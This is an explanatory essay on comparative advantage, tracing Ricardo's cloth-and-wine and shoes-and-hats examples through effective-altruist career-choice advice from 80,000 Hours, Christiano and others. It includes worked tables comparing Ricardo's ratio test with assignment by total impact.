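# Comparative advantage: from Ricardo to effective-altruist career choice

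## What did Ricardo show, and does it apply to people as well as countries?

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties, whether people, firms or countries, can both end up with more if each concentrates on the work that requires it to give up the least other work. This holds even when one of them is better at everything. The English economist David Ricardo gave the classic illustration in 1817, in an argument about foreign trade. From 2013, writers in effective altruism (a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money) adopted the principle as a rule for dividing jobs among people who share a goal. How well it applies to them depends on the conditions Ricardo's argument requires.

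Someone has an absolute advantage in a good when they can produce more of it than another party with the same time or resources. The opportunity cost of doing one thing is the best alternative they give up. Whoever has the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage, and finding it means comparing ratios of output.

CORE Econ's textbook unit *Technology and incentives* defines absolute and comparative advantage for "a person or a country" and illustrates them with two farmers. Greta can grow 1,250 apples or 50 tons of wheat in a year. Carlos, on poorer land, can grow 1,000 apples or 20 tons of wheat. Greta has the absolute advantage in both crops. She gives up 25 apples for each ton of wheat she grows, while Carlos gives up 50, so she has the comparative advantage in wheat. Carlos has the comparative advantage in apples because he gives up 0.02 tons of wheat for each apple, while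 Greta gives up 0.04. He would have no comparative advantage only if he were worse than Greta at both crops in exactly the same proportion.

### Cloth and wine

In *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo compared England with Portugal. His four figures are the numbers of men each country would need for a year to produce each good. The opportunity costs in the table follow from these figures.

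| | Men to make the cloth | Men to make the wine | Cost of one cloth, in wine | Cost of one wine, in cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.125 | 0.89 |

Textbooks read the figures as the labour needed to make one unit of each good. Suppose each country starts with just enough workers to make one unit of each, 220 in England and 170 in Portugal, so together they make 2 cloth and 2 wine. England moves its 120 winemakers into cloth, losing 1 wine and gaining 1.2 cloth. Portugal moves its 90 clothmakers into wine, losing 1 cloth and gaining 1.125 wine. Total output rises to 2.2 cloth and 2.125 wine, though nobody works longer or better than before. If they then swap one cloth for one wine, England ends up with 0.2 more cloth than before and Portugal with 0.125 more wine. Any rate between 0.83 and 1.125 wine per cloth leaves both better off.

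In the modern version of Ricardo's model, lower wages let the less productive country export, which is why a Portuguese merchant would buy English cloth that took more labour to make than the local product. Ruffin, in *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage* (2002), states that the ratio of the two countries' wages must lie between their productivity ratios in the two goods. With Ricardo's figures, English wages must be between two-thirds and nine-tenths of Portuguese wages. Above nine-tenths, English cloth is too expensive to sell in Portugal, and below two-thirds, the English could undercut Portuguese wine as well.

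Historians of economics dispute that Ricardo meant any of this. He writes of "the cloth" and "the wine" and never mentions a unit. Ruffin, like the economist Piero Sraffa in 1930, takes the figures as the labour needed to produce the quantities the two countries actually traded. On this reading, England trades cloth that took 100 men to make for wine that would have taken 120, which saves the work of 20 men, and Portugal saves the work of 10. Bernhofen and Brown (2018) argue in *On the Genius Behind David Ricardo's 1817 Formulation of Comparative Advantage* that the chapter makes little logical sense if the figures are labour per unit. Their view is understandable, because Ricardo concludes that England should import wine before he gives any figures for Portugal.

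Morales Meoqui (2023), in *The Demystification of David Ricardo's Famous Four Numbers*, goes further and denies that Ricardo was trying to prove a law of comparative advantage at all. On this account, the numbers were meant only to illustrate an exception to Ricardo's theory of value. Ricardo thought that goods exchange roughly in proportion to the labour in them within a country, but not between countries, because capital does not cross borders easily enough to level out profits. Madarász (2024), in *Cloth for wine*, reviews the long dispute over the four numbers, and over whether the credit belongs to Ricardo or to a contemporary, Robert Torrens, and reports no consensus. Labour costs like those in the table imply a gain from trade regardless of what Ricardo had in mind or who thought of it first.

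### Shoes and hats

Ricardo compared ratios explicitly in a footnote to the same chapter, using people as his example. Two men can both make shoes and hats, and one is better at both, by a fifth at hats and a third at shoes. Ricardo asks whether they would not both be better off if the better man made only shoes and the other made only hats.

Ricardo gives only the percentages, so this example assumes that the weaker man can make 100 shoes or 100 hats in a given time. The stronger man can then make 133.3 shoes or 120 hats. For each shoe, the weaker man gives up one hat and the stronger man gives up 0.9 of a hat, so the stronger man has the comparative advantage in shoes.

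| How the men spend their time | Shoes | Hats |
|---|---|---|
| Each splits his time equally | 116.7 | 110 |
| Weaker man only hats, stronger man one-twelfth hats and the rest shoes | 122.2 | 110 |
| Weaker man only hats, stronger man only shoes | 133.3 | 100 |
| Weaker man only shoes, stronger man only hats | 100 | 120 |

If the weaker man makes hats full time and the stronger man spends a twelfth of his time helping, they produce the same 110 hats as when each divides his time equally between hats and shoes, plus about five and a half more shoes, which is a clear gain. Complete specialisation, which Ricardo recommends in his footnote, yields even more shoes but ten fewer hats. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much people want those ten hats.

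Comparative advantage determines who should switch jobs first, and demand determines how many people need to switch. Suppose both men start out making shoes and the town begins to want hats. The weaker man should switch first, because he gives up one shoe for each hat he makes, while the stronger man would give up 1.11. The stronger man should start making hats only if the town wants more than the 100 that the weaker man has time to make. A person who knows their comparative advantage therefore knows their place in the order, but they also need to know the demand to tell which job to do.

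Ricardo also asked whether specialising was in both men's interests, which is a separate question from whether it raised their joint output. Morales Meoqui objects that nobody can tell whether the stronger man should stick to shoes without knowing how many hats a shoe will buy. The objection is correct but incomplete. Both men gain if a shoe buys between 0.9 of a hat and one hat. Below that range the stronger man does better making his own hats, and above it the weaker man does better making his own shoes. Gehrke (2024), in *George Grote's manuscript essay on "Foreign trade"*, expresses the same range in terms of pay, saying that the stronger man's labour must earn between 20 and 33 per cent more than the weaker man's. At equal pay the stronger man would lose by trading, because he would give a day's shoes for a day of the other man's hats, when he could have made more hats than that himself.

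In the essay that Gehrke edits, George Grote raises a deeper doubt about applying the principle inside one country. Grote, a banker who later became a historian of Greece, sent the essay to Ricardo in March 1819. He argued that if Cornwall were better than Devonshire at making both wine and cloth, the two counties would not trade, because Devonshire's capital would move to Cornwall. In his view, only the barriers between nations kept the same thing from happening to England and Portugal. Ricardo had come close to saying so himself in the main text, where he denies that individuals of one country could exchange the produce of 100 men's labour for that of 80.

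Gehrke replies that trade based on comparative advantage can also arise within a country, provided that lasting differences in pay already exist and fall in the right range. This seems correct, and it suggests why the principle suits people. Although capital can leave Devonshire, the weaker man can't transfer his hours to the stronger man, who has only a limited number of his own. So the principle applies to people as long as each person's time and skill stay with that person.

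### What the argument needs

The result in the table depends on one man being able to spend a twelfth of his time on one trade and the rest on the other. Suppose instead that each man has to stay in one trade, and that the town needs 110 hats, more than the weaker man can make. The only way to get 110 hats and any shoes is then for the stronger man to make hats and the weaker man to make shoes, which is the reverse of the assignment by comparative advantage. This problem may arise with two or ten people, but it evens out with thousands, because moving a few people between trades has the same effect as dividing one man's time.

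A man with 133 shoes and no hat also needs a way to get a hat, usually by trading but possibly by sharing a common stock with the other man. In *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth imagines a dictator of some islands under embargo who wants as much construction as possible and has to order some people to grow bananas to feed the builders. The dictator should pick the people with the greatest comparative advantage in bananas, even though no one trades. Some commenters replied that peaceful exchange was the whole point of Ricardo's idea. That is fair as history, but the table of shoes and hats doesn't include exchange either, and shows only the best use of two men's time for anyone who cares about the total.

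The dictator needs to know what every islander would produce in each job. In a market, prices carry much of that information. When there are many goods, comparing them two at a time isn't enough, and johnswentworth gives a more general rule in the comments, which is to produce whatever is worth most at economy-wide prices. If an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a banana 3, a grower who could produce one apple, one orange or a quarter of a banana should grow oranges. The grower doesn't need to know what anyone else could produce. Without prices, somebody has to find that information another way.

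The rule also assumes, chiefly, that returns do not keep increasing as more effort goes into one good. Real work often violates this assumption because people improve with practice. CORE Econ's *Specialization, comparative advantage, and markets* plots the hours the Ford Motor Company needed to build each armoured truck of one model in Chicago between 1943 and 1945. The hours fell steeply over the early trucks and then levelled off. Where that happens, a small or accidental head start can grow into a large advantage, and today's ratios are a poor guide to next year's. Switching can also reduce the gain from specializing. Keen, in *The Deliberate Deception in Ricardo's Defence of Comparative Advantage*, objects that workers may change industries but fixed capital cannot, and accuses Ricardo of having known it. Long professional training is somewhat like fixed capital, because it can be hard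 to use in another career.

Ricardo also stressed that his argument depends on producers staying where they are. By Ruffin's count, 485 of the 973 words in Ricardo's explanation of the principle concern the immobility of capital and labour. Ricardo acknowledged that, without this immobility, the capitalists of England and the consumers of both countries would do best if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth. On the textbook figures, if England's 220 workers could move to Portugal and work as the Portuguese do, the combined workforce could make the same 2.2 units of cloth and 2.4 units of wine, up from 2.125. Specialising by comparative advantage is the best that two parties can do when the more productive one's advantage cannot spread to the other. If the stronger man owed his lead to a tool, and the weaker man could buy a copy, the case for their division of labour would disappear.

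It is less clear how mobile capital and labour can be before the principle fails. Ruffin cites later models in which capital moves freely but labour does not, and every country can still compete in world markets, provided its people can survive on what they earn. Gehrke cites others in which a country may be unable to compete in anything.

The principle also doesn't determine how the gain is divided. John Stuart Mill addressed this question, which he thought Ricardo had left alone, in *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations* (1844). In his example, 10 yards of cloth take as much labour to make as 15 yards of linen in England and 20 in Germany, so 10 yards of cloth can trade for anywhere from 15 to 20 yards of linen. At 18, England gains 3 yards of linen on every 15 and Germany saves 2 on every 20. The strength of each country's demand for the other's good determines the rate, and Mill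 expected the split to be unequal far more often than equal. If the Germans wanted a fixed amount of cloth and would take no more whatever the rate, while the English were eager for linen, Germany could end up with nearly all the gain.

Power can also determine how the gains from trade are divided. johnswentworth describes a government that controls the only river by which salt reaches inland farmers. The trade is profitable only because the farmers and the distant salt mine have different opportunity costs, and the government takes that profit by charging the farmers as much as they can pay.

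## How did effective altruists turn it into a rule for choosing jobs, and is it still Ricardo's?

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helped start the effective altruism movement, advises people on choosing careers that do the most good. Some have to choose between direct work, such as research or running a charity, and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The choice resembles trade because one person supplies money and another supplies work.

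### Hiring someone else

In some rough draft notes, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2013) compared working on a project with paying someone else to do it. In his example, a volunteer produces value V on the project. The volunteer could instead take an unrelated job with salary S and use the money to hire Alice, who earns S′ elsewhere and would produce V′ on the project. Alice will switch for roughly S′, so the salary buys S/S′ of her time, which produces V′ × S/S′ of value. That is more than V only if V′/S′ is greater than V/S.

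Suppose the donor could either produce 10 units of value a year on the project or earn $100,000, and Alice earns $50,000. If Alice would produce 6 units a year, the donor can fund two people like her and get 12 units, so earning to give produces more. If she would produce only 4, the two hires produce 8, so the donor would do more good by working on the project.

This is Ricardo's test, with money as the traded good. In the first case, each unit of project work costs the donor $10,000 in lost salary and costs Alice about $8,300. Alice has the lower opportunity cost, so she should do the project and the donor should earn. The model also has two features that Ricardo's argument relies on. Money divides easily, so a salary can hire two people or half of one person's time. And the donor can tell from Alice's wage what Alice would give up, without knowing anything about her present job.

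Since only the ratios count, being better at everything makes no difference. Christiano used this against a popular argument for earning to give. A talented young person might expect to make $20 million over a career in finance or technology, which seems like enough to employ several researchers for life. But people that capable could earn $20 million themselves, so they would have little reason to consider a research job that pays several times less. An equally good replacement should therefore cost about as much as the donor earns, in which case the donor gains nothing by earning to give instead of doing the research.

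So earning to give needs a real difference between the donor and the replacement, and Christiano lists four. The donor's skills may be irrelevant to the project. Other people may enjoy the project more than the donor does. The donor may be unusually willing to work 80-hour weeks in a career that rewards them. Or other supporters may accept a pay cut for the cause but refuse to donate to it.

Two larger considerations conflict. Most skills are useful to some employer, but a given project may not need them, which favours earning. The case for direct work is that people who care about a project work harder on it in ways no employer can monitor. Christiano thought the second consideration usually mattered more, and recommended direct work except for people particularly suited to a lucrative career.

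That recommendation rests on Christiano's assumption that the project would otherwise hire someone reasonably able but not very committed. If a project instead has more committed applicants than it can pay, some of them must earn, and they should be the ones with the greatest comparative advantage in earning. If two people do direct work for every one who earns, the third with the greatest advantage should earn. Each person is then compared with others who share the goal, and no longer with the labour market at large.

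### What the other person does next

In 2016, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, applied this narrower comparison to jobs in general. In 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination*, which recommends Christiano's notes, Todd criticised what he called the single-player approach, in which a person works out their impact by holding everyone else's choices fixed. He thought this had worked well enough in the movement's early days, but not in a community of thousands who change their plans in response to each other.

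He mainly criticised a simple use of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do a job equally well if a given person did not take it. Suppose Amy is slightly better than Bob at a job they both want. If Amy takes it, Bob does something else useful. A single-player thinker ignores that other work and concludes that Amy adds very little by taking the job. When 80,000 Hours was hiring a researcher, several candidates stayed away because they thought they were replaceable. The organisation hired Rob Wiblin, who had to leave his post as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague gave half his time to filling that post, and the project he had been working on then had to look for a director.

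Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, apologised for 80,000 Hours' part in spreading the simple version. He argued that the chain of replacements ends when somebody takes either a job that would have stayed empty or the best job that nobody had yet thought worth filling. Even if Amy is fully replaceable, she therefore adds one more person to the community's useful work, provided that Bob shares the goal. Todd agreed that Bob's next move can safely be ignored if Bob would otherwise have gone into a random corporate job.

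80,000 Hours made this into a general method in 2018. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls it the portfolio approach, a name it credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, and sets out three steps:

1. List the best opportunities open to the community as a whole.
2. Work out the allocation of people to those opportunities that would do the most good.
3. Choose the job that moves the community towards that allocation.

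One of its examples is a good software engineer who would be only average at operations, the work of keeping an organisation running. Considered alone, the engineer seems to do more good by working in software and donating. But if the other candidate for the operations job could earn even more in finance, the engineer should take the operations job so that the other candidate can work in finance and donate.

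Nobody in the example pays anyone to switch, unlike in Ricardo, where producers trade only if the terms suit both. People who care only about the total don't need to agree on terms, but they also lose the prices they could have used to decide which job to take. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, also from 2018, concedes that if pay matched the social value of work, people could take the best-paid job. Since it doesn't, somebody has to estimate what each person would achieve in each role, and the others have to be willing to act on the estimate.

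Todd had done this himself in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when he and a man called Matt were both considering whether to run the organisation or earn to give. They judged that Todd would be better at running it and that Matt could earn more. Todd became chief executive, and Matt became one of its largest early donors and gave several other charities their first funding. Todd says the organisation would never have existed if both had chosen to earn, and would have struggled for money if both had worked there.

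The two men coordinated successfully, but their case is weak evidence for comparative advantage in particular. Each took the job at which he was better than the other, so absolute advantage would have led to the same division. The two principles can lead to different divisions only when one person is better at both jobs.

### Carlie and Dave

The article on comparative advantage has an example of that kind. Carlie and Dave can each do research or outreach, with these results in units of impact:

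| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If each role has room for any number of people, both should do outreach, for a total of 11. Now suppose each role has room for only one person, and a second adds nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, the total is 8. If they swap, it is 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is better at outreach than at research and Carlie is a better researcher than he is.

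80,000 Hours uses three terms to describe Dave's position. His single-player advantage is outreach, the job in which he would have the most impact if everyone else's choices stayed fixed. His personal fit is how productive he would be in a job over the long term, relative to others likely to take it. He is 50 per cent as productive as Carlie in research and 57 per cent as productive in outreach, so his personal fit is also better in outreach. His comparative advantage, however, is research, because 80,000 Hours defines the term as the job in which a person has the most impact, taking into account that people can coordinate.

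The answer depends on Carlie and Dave responding to each other. If Dave insists on outreach whatever Carlie does, she should do research, where she adds 2 units instead of none. In Ricardo's sense, her comparative advantage depends only on what they can each produce, so Dave's insistence would not change it.

### Differences or ratios

80,000 Hours explains the result by saying that Carlie would give up 5 units of impact by doing research and Dave only 3. That is correct, but Ricardo's comparison uses the opportunity cost per unit, which the article does not calculate. From the article's figures, Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, and Dave gives up 4. In Ricardo's sense, then, Carlie has the comparative advantage in research and Dave has it in outreach, the opposite of what the article concludes.

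The article compares Dave with Carlie in the same way that Ricardo compared his makers of shoes and hats. Dave is 50 per cent as productive as Carlie in research and 57 per cent as productive in outreach, so outreach is his comparative advantage in Ricardo's sense, though the article calls it his better personal fit.

Ricardo's test fails here because there is only one research place, and either person would fill it completely. Carlie would do twice as much research as Dave, but she can't do Dave's amount in half a place and spend the rest of her time on outreach. Adding people and places does not change this. With 100 Carlies, 100 Daves and 100 places in each role, the Daves should still do the research, because the total is then 800, compared with 600 if the Carlies do it.

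The result changes if the community needs a set amount of research rather than a set number of researchers. Suppose it needs 100 units. If the 100 Daves produce them, the Carlies can produce 700 units of outreach. But 50 Carlies could produce the same research, leaving everyone else to produce 750 units of outreach. In this case, Ricardo's test correctly assigns the research to Carlies.

Economists who study how workers are matched to jobs draw the same distinction. Heckman's *Notes on "Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities"* (2023) sets out a 1957 model by Koopmans and Beckmann in which each firm can take only one worker. One worker would produce 1 at the first firm and 9 at the second, and another would produce 2 and 11. The first worker has the comparative advantage at the second firm, because 9 to 1 is a higher ratio than 11 to 2. But placing the workers that way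 yields a total of 11, while the reverse yields 12. If the second firm could take both, they would produce 20. Heckman concludes that neither absolute nor comparative advantage determines the assignment. It depends on all the output given up when one worker fills a place that another could have had.

Comparative advantage applies best when jobs are open to anyone who wants them. Autor's *Comparative Advantage* (2026) traces the formal study of it among workers to a 1951 article by A. D. Roy about people choosing between fishing and hunting. Heckman's *Wage Equations Part 1* (2023) describes Roy's model as comparative advantage without one-to-one matching, since anyone can fish without taking someone else's place. Costrell and Loury's *Distribution of Ability* (2004) reports that Michael Sattinger's 1993 survey of the field also separates assignment by comparative advantage from assignment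 where workers' outputs depend on each other.

Usage varies, though. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong applies the phrase "comparative advantage" to two workers who must fill two jobs, and chooses the assignment with the larger total, 14 units rather than 13. The better worker is ahead by 50 per cent in one job and 12.5 per cent in the other, and comparing ratios happens to give the same answer as comparing totals. 80,000 Hours uses the phrase in much the same way, but with numbers for which the two methods give different answers.

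### When outputs multiply

So far, total impact has been the impact of research plus the impact of outreach. 80,000 Hours also considers work in which two impacts multiply, so that improving one makes the other worth more. Events and marketing are an example, since each is useless without the other. In an appendix, 80,000 Hours multiplies Carlie's and Dave's outputs and reports that the example still works, with Dave in research.

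It works because the appendix has a different table. Dave's outreach is 3 there instead of 4, and the article does not mention the change, which may be a slip. Multiplying the original figures reverses the result:

| | Added | Multiplied | Multiplied, with Dave's outreach at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie in outreach, Dave in research | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 7 × 1 = 7 |
| Carlie in research, Dave in outreach | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

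With the original figure of 4, Ricardo's test assigns research to Carlie and outreach to Dave. If the figure is lowered to 3, Dave gives up 3 units of outreach for each unit of research, less than Carlie's 3.5, so the two methods no longer conflict and both assign research to Dave.

Suppose Carlie and Dave are to fill two jobs, one in research and one in outreach. Carlie would produce a₁ in research and a₂ in outreach, and Dave would produce b₁ and b₂. If their impacts add, Carlie should do research when a₁ + b₂ is greater than a₂ + b₁, or equivalently when the difference a₁ − a₂ is greater than the difference b₁ − b₂. If their impacts multiply, she should do research when a₁ × b₂ is greater than a₂ × b₁, or equivalently when the ratio a₁/a₂ is greater than the ratio b₁/b₂.

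The stronger person should take the job where their lead is largest, but which job that is can depend on how the lead is measured. Carlie leads by 3 units in outreach and only 1 in research, but by 75 per cent in outreach and 100 per cent in research. She should do outreach if impacts add, because the lead in units is then what matters, and research if they multiply, because the percentage lead is. The two measures can disagree only when one person is at least as good as the other at both jobs, which is why Todd and Matt never had to choose between the measures.

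Trade theory has a counterpart to the multiplied case. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.581 International Trade* (2013) cite Ronald Jones's 1961 result that, with many countries and many goods, the efficient assignment of countries to goods maximises the sum of the logarithms of their productivities. This is the same as maximising the product of the productivities, so Jones's rule reduces to Ricardo's ratios when there are two countries and two goods.

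If Carlie and Dave are joining two unrelated charities, the good they do adds up, and Dave should take the research job. If they are founding one organisation in which outreach spreads the research findings, their contributions come closer to multiplying, and Carlie should do the research. 80,000 Hours thinks that most communities need roles that support each other in this way, which would make its own main example less typical than the opposite case.

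Ratios also matter again when people can donate. In another example from the same article, there are 30 people like Carlie, who can each produce 3 units in direct work or donate $4, and 30 like Dave, who can each produce 1 unit or donate $2. Every direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves donate, their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies donate instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves, who together produce only 60 units.

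Moving one Carlie from earning into direct work costs the community $6 in lost donations and pay, or $2 for each unit of impact produced. Moving one Dave costs $4 for a single unit. The comparison has to use ratios, because nobody can subtract dollars from units of impact without first putting a price on one of them. This is Christiano's model again, with colleagues instead of strangers. He also noticed that it starts to fail when managers' time is scarce. A worker who does two-thirds as much as another may be worth far less than two-thirds as much, because they take up just as much of their managers' time. A charity that can manage only a few people has few places to offer, even if it has plenty of money.

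80,000 Hours' definition covers all these cases because it refers to whichever job turns out best, without specifying how to find it. It also covers two people with identical skills. Suppose both could produce 2 in research or 7 in outreach, with one place in each. One of them should do research, and by this definition research is that person's comparative advantage, though Ricardo would have said that neither person had one.

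Mixing the new definition with the old test can lead people to choose the wrong job. In 2016, 80,000 Hours advised readers to compare their earning power with that of others in the community, then do the same for their potential in direct work, and pursue whichever they were relatively best at. If Dave read that as a comparison of percentages and applied it to research and outreach, he would choose outreach. He and Carlie could produce 8 units together, but with him in outreach, they would produce 7 if she stayed there too, or 6 if she moved to research to make room for him.

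## Can a person find out where their comparative advantage lies?

Unlike Carlie and Dave, people choosing real jobs don't know exactly what each person would produce in each job. To judge their personal fit with a job, they only need to know how good they are compared with others in that field. To find their comparative advantage, 80,000 Hours points out, they also need to know how good other members of the community would be at every option they are considering.

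Comparing two people across two jobs requires four estimates of impact. If total impact is the sum of each person's impact, the comparison uses all four, so if each is typically off by 10 units, independently of the others, the comparison is typically off by 20. Often there is also a third person, who would take the first job if the chooser took the second, and the chooser may not know who that is. The chooser can't read any of this from prices. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests that people first rank jobs by single-player advantage, then change the ranking only as far as their evidence about others justifies.

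### Asking employers

Employers have some of the missing information. 80,000 Hours suggested asking them how much impact an applicant would have in the role compared with the other candidates. The applicant can get a rough value for their work by asking how large a yearly donation the organisation would find as good as employing them. The applicant should then ask what the runner-up would do without the job.

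Suppose an employer values an applicant's work at $150,000 a year and the runner-up's at $100,000, and the applicant could otherwise donate $60,000. If the runner-up's alternative has no social value, the applicant should step aside, because the runner-up's work plus the donation is worth $160,000. If the runner-up would do work worth $80,000 elsewhere, the applicant should take the job, because their combined work is then worth $230,000.

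Replaceability matters less when the best candidate is far ahead of the next. In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd thought the top candidate might have twice the impact of the person who would otherwise get the job, in which case replaceability would cut the top candidate's impact by at most half. He expected such gaps even in hiring rounds with hundreds of applicants, because he thought ability varied most at the very top. He accepted that replaceability matters more when organisations can't manage many people, since the runner-up may then have no better option than to earn and donate.

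Employers' own figures suggest a smaller gap. Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, asked 25 people at a meeting of decision makers from effective-altruist organisations how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first. The average answer was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one, about a third of what respondents wanted for leaving the post empty. The highest answers were hundreds of times the lowest, and some respondents found the questions too difficult. One commenter on Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), a forum post by a frustrated job applicant, thought even a third was too much, because somebody else might well come first if the employer ran the same round again with different test questions.

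In 2013, Christiano gave reasons to distrust the donation question. An able person would probably both work well and earn well, but the employer and the applicant each know only part of what they need to judge that ability. Suppose the employer overrates an applicant and would want $120,000 a year in donations to give them up, while the applicant modestly expects to be able to donate only $80,000. Direct work then looks better, but perhaps only because the two judge the same ability differently.

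The employer also has an incentive to name a high figure. It gets all of the applicant's work if it hires them, but the donation might go to another charity or never arrive. Christiano preferred to compare the applicant with the organisation's marginal hire and ask which of them is better suited to the job, relative to their other options. A mistake about the applicant's general ability matters less in this comparison, because it shifts the estimates for both careers in the same direction.

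In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of organisations how much in donations they would give up to keep a recent hire. The median answers were several hundred thousand dollars for junior staff and millions for senior staff, and readers wondered why these organisations turned away people who seemed qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* that the figures were for people the organisations had already found, trained and come to trust. Senior staff would still have to spend that time on a new applicant, who may not work out. The person who wrote the survey question conceded that its framing was probably a mistake.

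### Scarce skills and relative fit

80,000 Hours also recommended surveys of the skills that organisations need. A person also needs to know how many others have those skills, because a skill can be both in demand and common. In 2018, for example, the community wanted more philosophical research, but it had attracted so many good philosophers that few people could meet the standard. 80,000 Hours had no survey of members' skills at the time, so it relied on its impression that software engineering, mathematics and philosophy were common and operations skills were scarce.

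In the survey by Moss and Sleegers, respondents rated how valuable it would be to recruit for various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training averaged 3.0. Management and government expertise were also near the top, and many technical skills were lower down. Respondents disagreed considerably about most of the skills.

To use this kind of evidence, 80,000 Hours added relative fit to its career framework. Relative fit is how good a person would be at a job compared with other members of the same community. The article combines it with the other factors in a formula, which it offers only as a rough guide:

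Long-term impact = (C + R) × (P + F)

C is the career capital a job could bring, meaning the skills, connections and reputation that help someone later. R is the role's potential impact, P is personal fit and F is relative fit. Suppose C and R add up to 10 for both research and operations. An analytical person might score 1.4 for personal fit in research and 1 in operations. In a community full of analytical people, the same person might score only 0.9 for relative fit in research but 1.5 in operations. Multiplying 10 by the sum of the two fit scores gives 25 for operations and 23 for research, although personal fit alone would favour research.

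80,000 Hours kept personal fit in the formula partly because people who are good at their jobs gain more career capital and are more likely to stay. Personal fit is also a safeguard, since single-player advantage is the better guide if other members don't adjust to a person's choice or if the person doesn't fully share the others' aims.

The formula fails on the article's own example, however. Dave's relative fit favours outreach, because he is closer to Carlie's level there than in research. His personal fit and the greater impact of the role also favour outreach. The formula favours research only if he assumes that another person in outreach would add almost nothing once Carlie is there. To assume that, he has to know what Carlie will do, which is the information he was missing.

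### Compared with whom?

Relative fit also depends on the comparison group. Melchin (2018), in *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, argued that effective altruists should usually compare themselves with the whole community, but often compare themselves with their friends, who tend to be like them. Someone whose friends are all better at starting new projects may decide not to start one, even though the community has too few people who can. The community can also be the wrong comparison group if outsiders would do the job just as well. Melchin's example is development economists at organisations like the United Nations.

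80,000 Hours agreed about friends and also warned against comparing oneself with the general public. A person with high earning power may decide to earn to give without realising that some people already in direct work could be donating over $500,000 a year. 80,000 Hours recommended surveys over gut impressions. For people who belong to several communities, it suggested weighting each by how much they share its aims and how much its members respond to them. This weighting is reasonable but requires still more estimates.

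One commenter on Melchin's post thought that people could skip most of these comparisons. If a community has 99 operations staff, the hundredth adds about as much as the 101st would, so a person can ask where they would add the most now. 80,000 Hours was unsure how much comparative advantage matters in large populations, for the same reason. Asking where one more person would add the most is useful because employers can estimate the value of another worker more easily than an applicant can estimate everyone else's abilities. But this only works if the number of jobs can grow, since the 101st person adds nothing if there is money for exactly 100.

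### When a newcomer is better

Another commenter on the same post raised a problem that a survey of present skills can't solve. Suppose C is 50 per cent better than D at operations and 75 per cent better at research. Operations is the higher priority, so C takes an operations job and D does research. Then the community grows, and someone better than C at operations, E, joins. By then C can't easily move into research. The commenter concluded that C should probably have done research from the start.

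That is too quick, because somebody had to do operations until E arrived. Suppose there is one operations job, D would produce 10 units in either role, and a unit of operations is worth two units of research. Suppose also that E would produce 20 units in operations or 10 in research. The yearly totals, measured in units of research, are then:

| | Before E joins | After E joins |
|---|---|---|
| C takes operations and stays there | 40 | 50 |
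| D takes operations and stays there | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| C takes operations, then moves to research to make room for E | 40 | 67.5 |
| D takes operations, then moves to research to make room for E | 37.5 | 67.5 |

If C and D would find it equally hard to leave operations, C should still take that job. C should do research only if D could leave operations and C could not. Putting D in operations then produces 2.5 fewer units a year at first and 17.5 more a year once E joins, so it is worth doing unless the wait for E is more than seven times as long as the period afterwards. When a shortage may not last, it matters a lot who can easily leave the job. Christiano made the related point that people early in their careers can have an advantage in scarce fields simply because they give up little by retraining.

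Melchin agreed with the commenter but wasn't sure what people should do about it. One reader pointed out that the community had been short of web developers, then AI strategy researchers, then operations staff. Since nobody could predict the next shortage precisely, this reader thought people with broad skills might as well do whatever was most needed at the time. Others suggested that people compare themselves with the whole world, because a growing community will probably come to resemble it. Another reader proposed estimating how each need would grow. A community ten times larger might need ten times as many operations staff, but only two to five times as many people with entrepreneurial skills. If so, C has less to worry about, since an employer could hire E without displacing anyone.

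### When nobody responds

The advice that Carlie should do research if Dave insists on outreach assumes that he already has the only outreach place. Carlie may not know whether he would give it up. Holding out for outreach produces 8 units if he moves to research and 4 if he doesn't, while doing research produces 6, so she should hold out only if he is more likely than not to move.

80,000 Hours thought that the community's responsiveness depends on whether people know what it needs, act on that knowledge, and agree about what is best. It judged that the community responds somewhat, though often slowly. In *Some stories about comparative advantage*, Kuhn describes running a student effective-altruism group despite not being the best fit, and being glad to have ignored comparative advantage. If nobody else would have done it, running the group may well have been Kuhn's comparative advantage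 in 80,000 Hours' sense.

An employer can also force a response by choosing between applicants. If Carlie and Dave both apply for the outreach job, the employer should choose Carlie. Even if Dave then does nothing useful, their total output is 7, compared with 6 if she had gone into research to avoid competing with him.

### Letting employers compare

West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, also wanted people to apply. West described potential applicants to the Centre for Effective Altruism who believed they were the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database, and concluded that their comparative advantage lay in staying there. They were ignoring demand, since the world may need a mediocre graphic designer at a charity more than a superb database specialist elsewhere.

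West added that applicants rarely know who else is available, so they should apply and let the hiring manager compare the candidates. The exception is when two friends are the only candidates for the same two jobs. West had found that the theory of comparative advantage misled people more often than it helped them.

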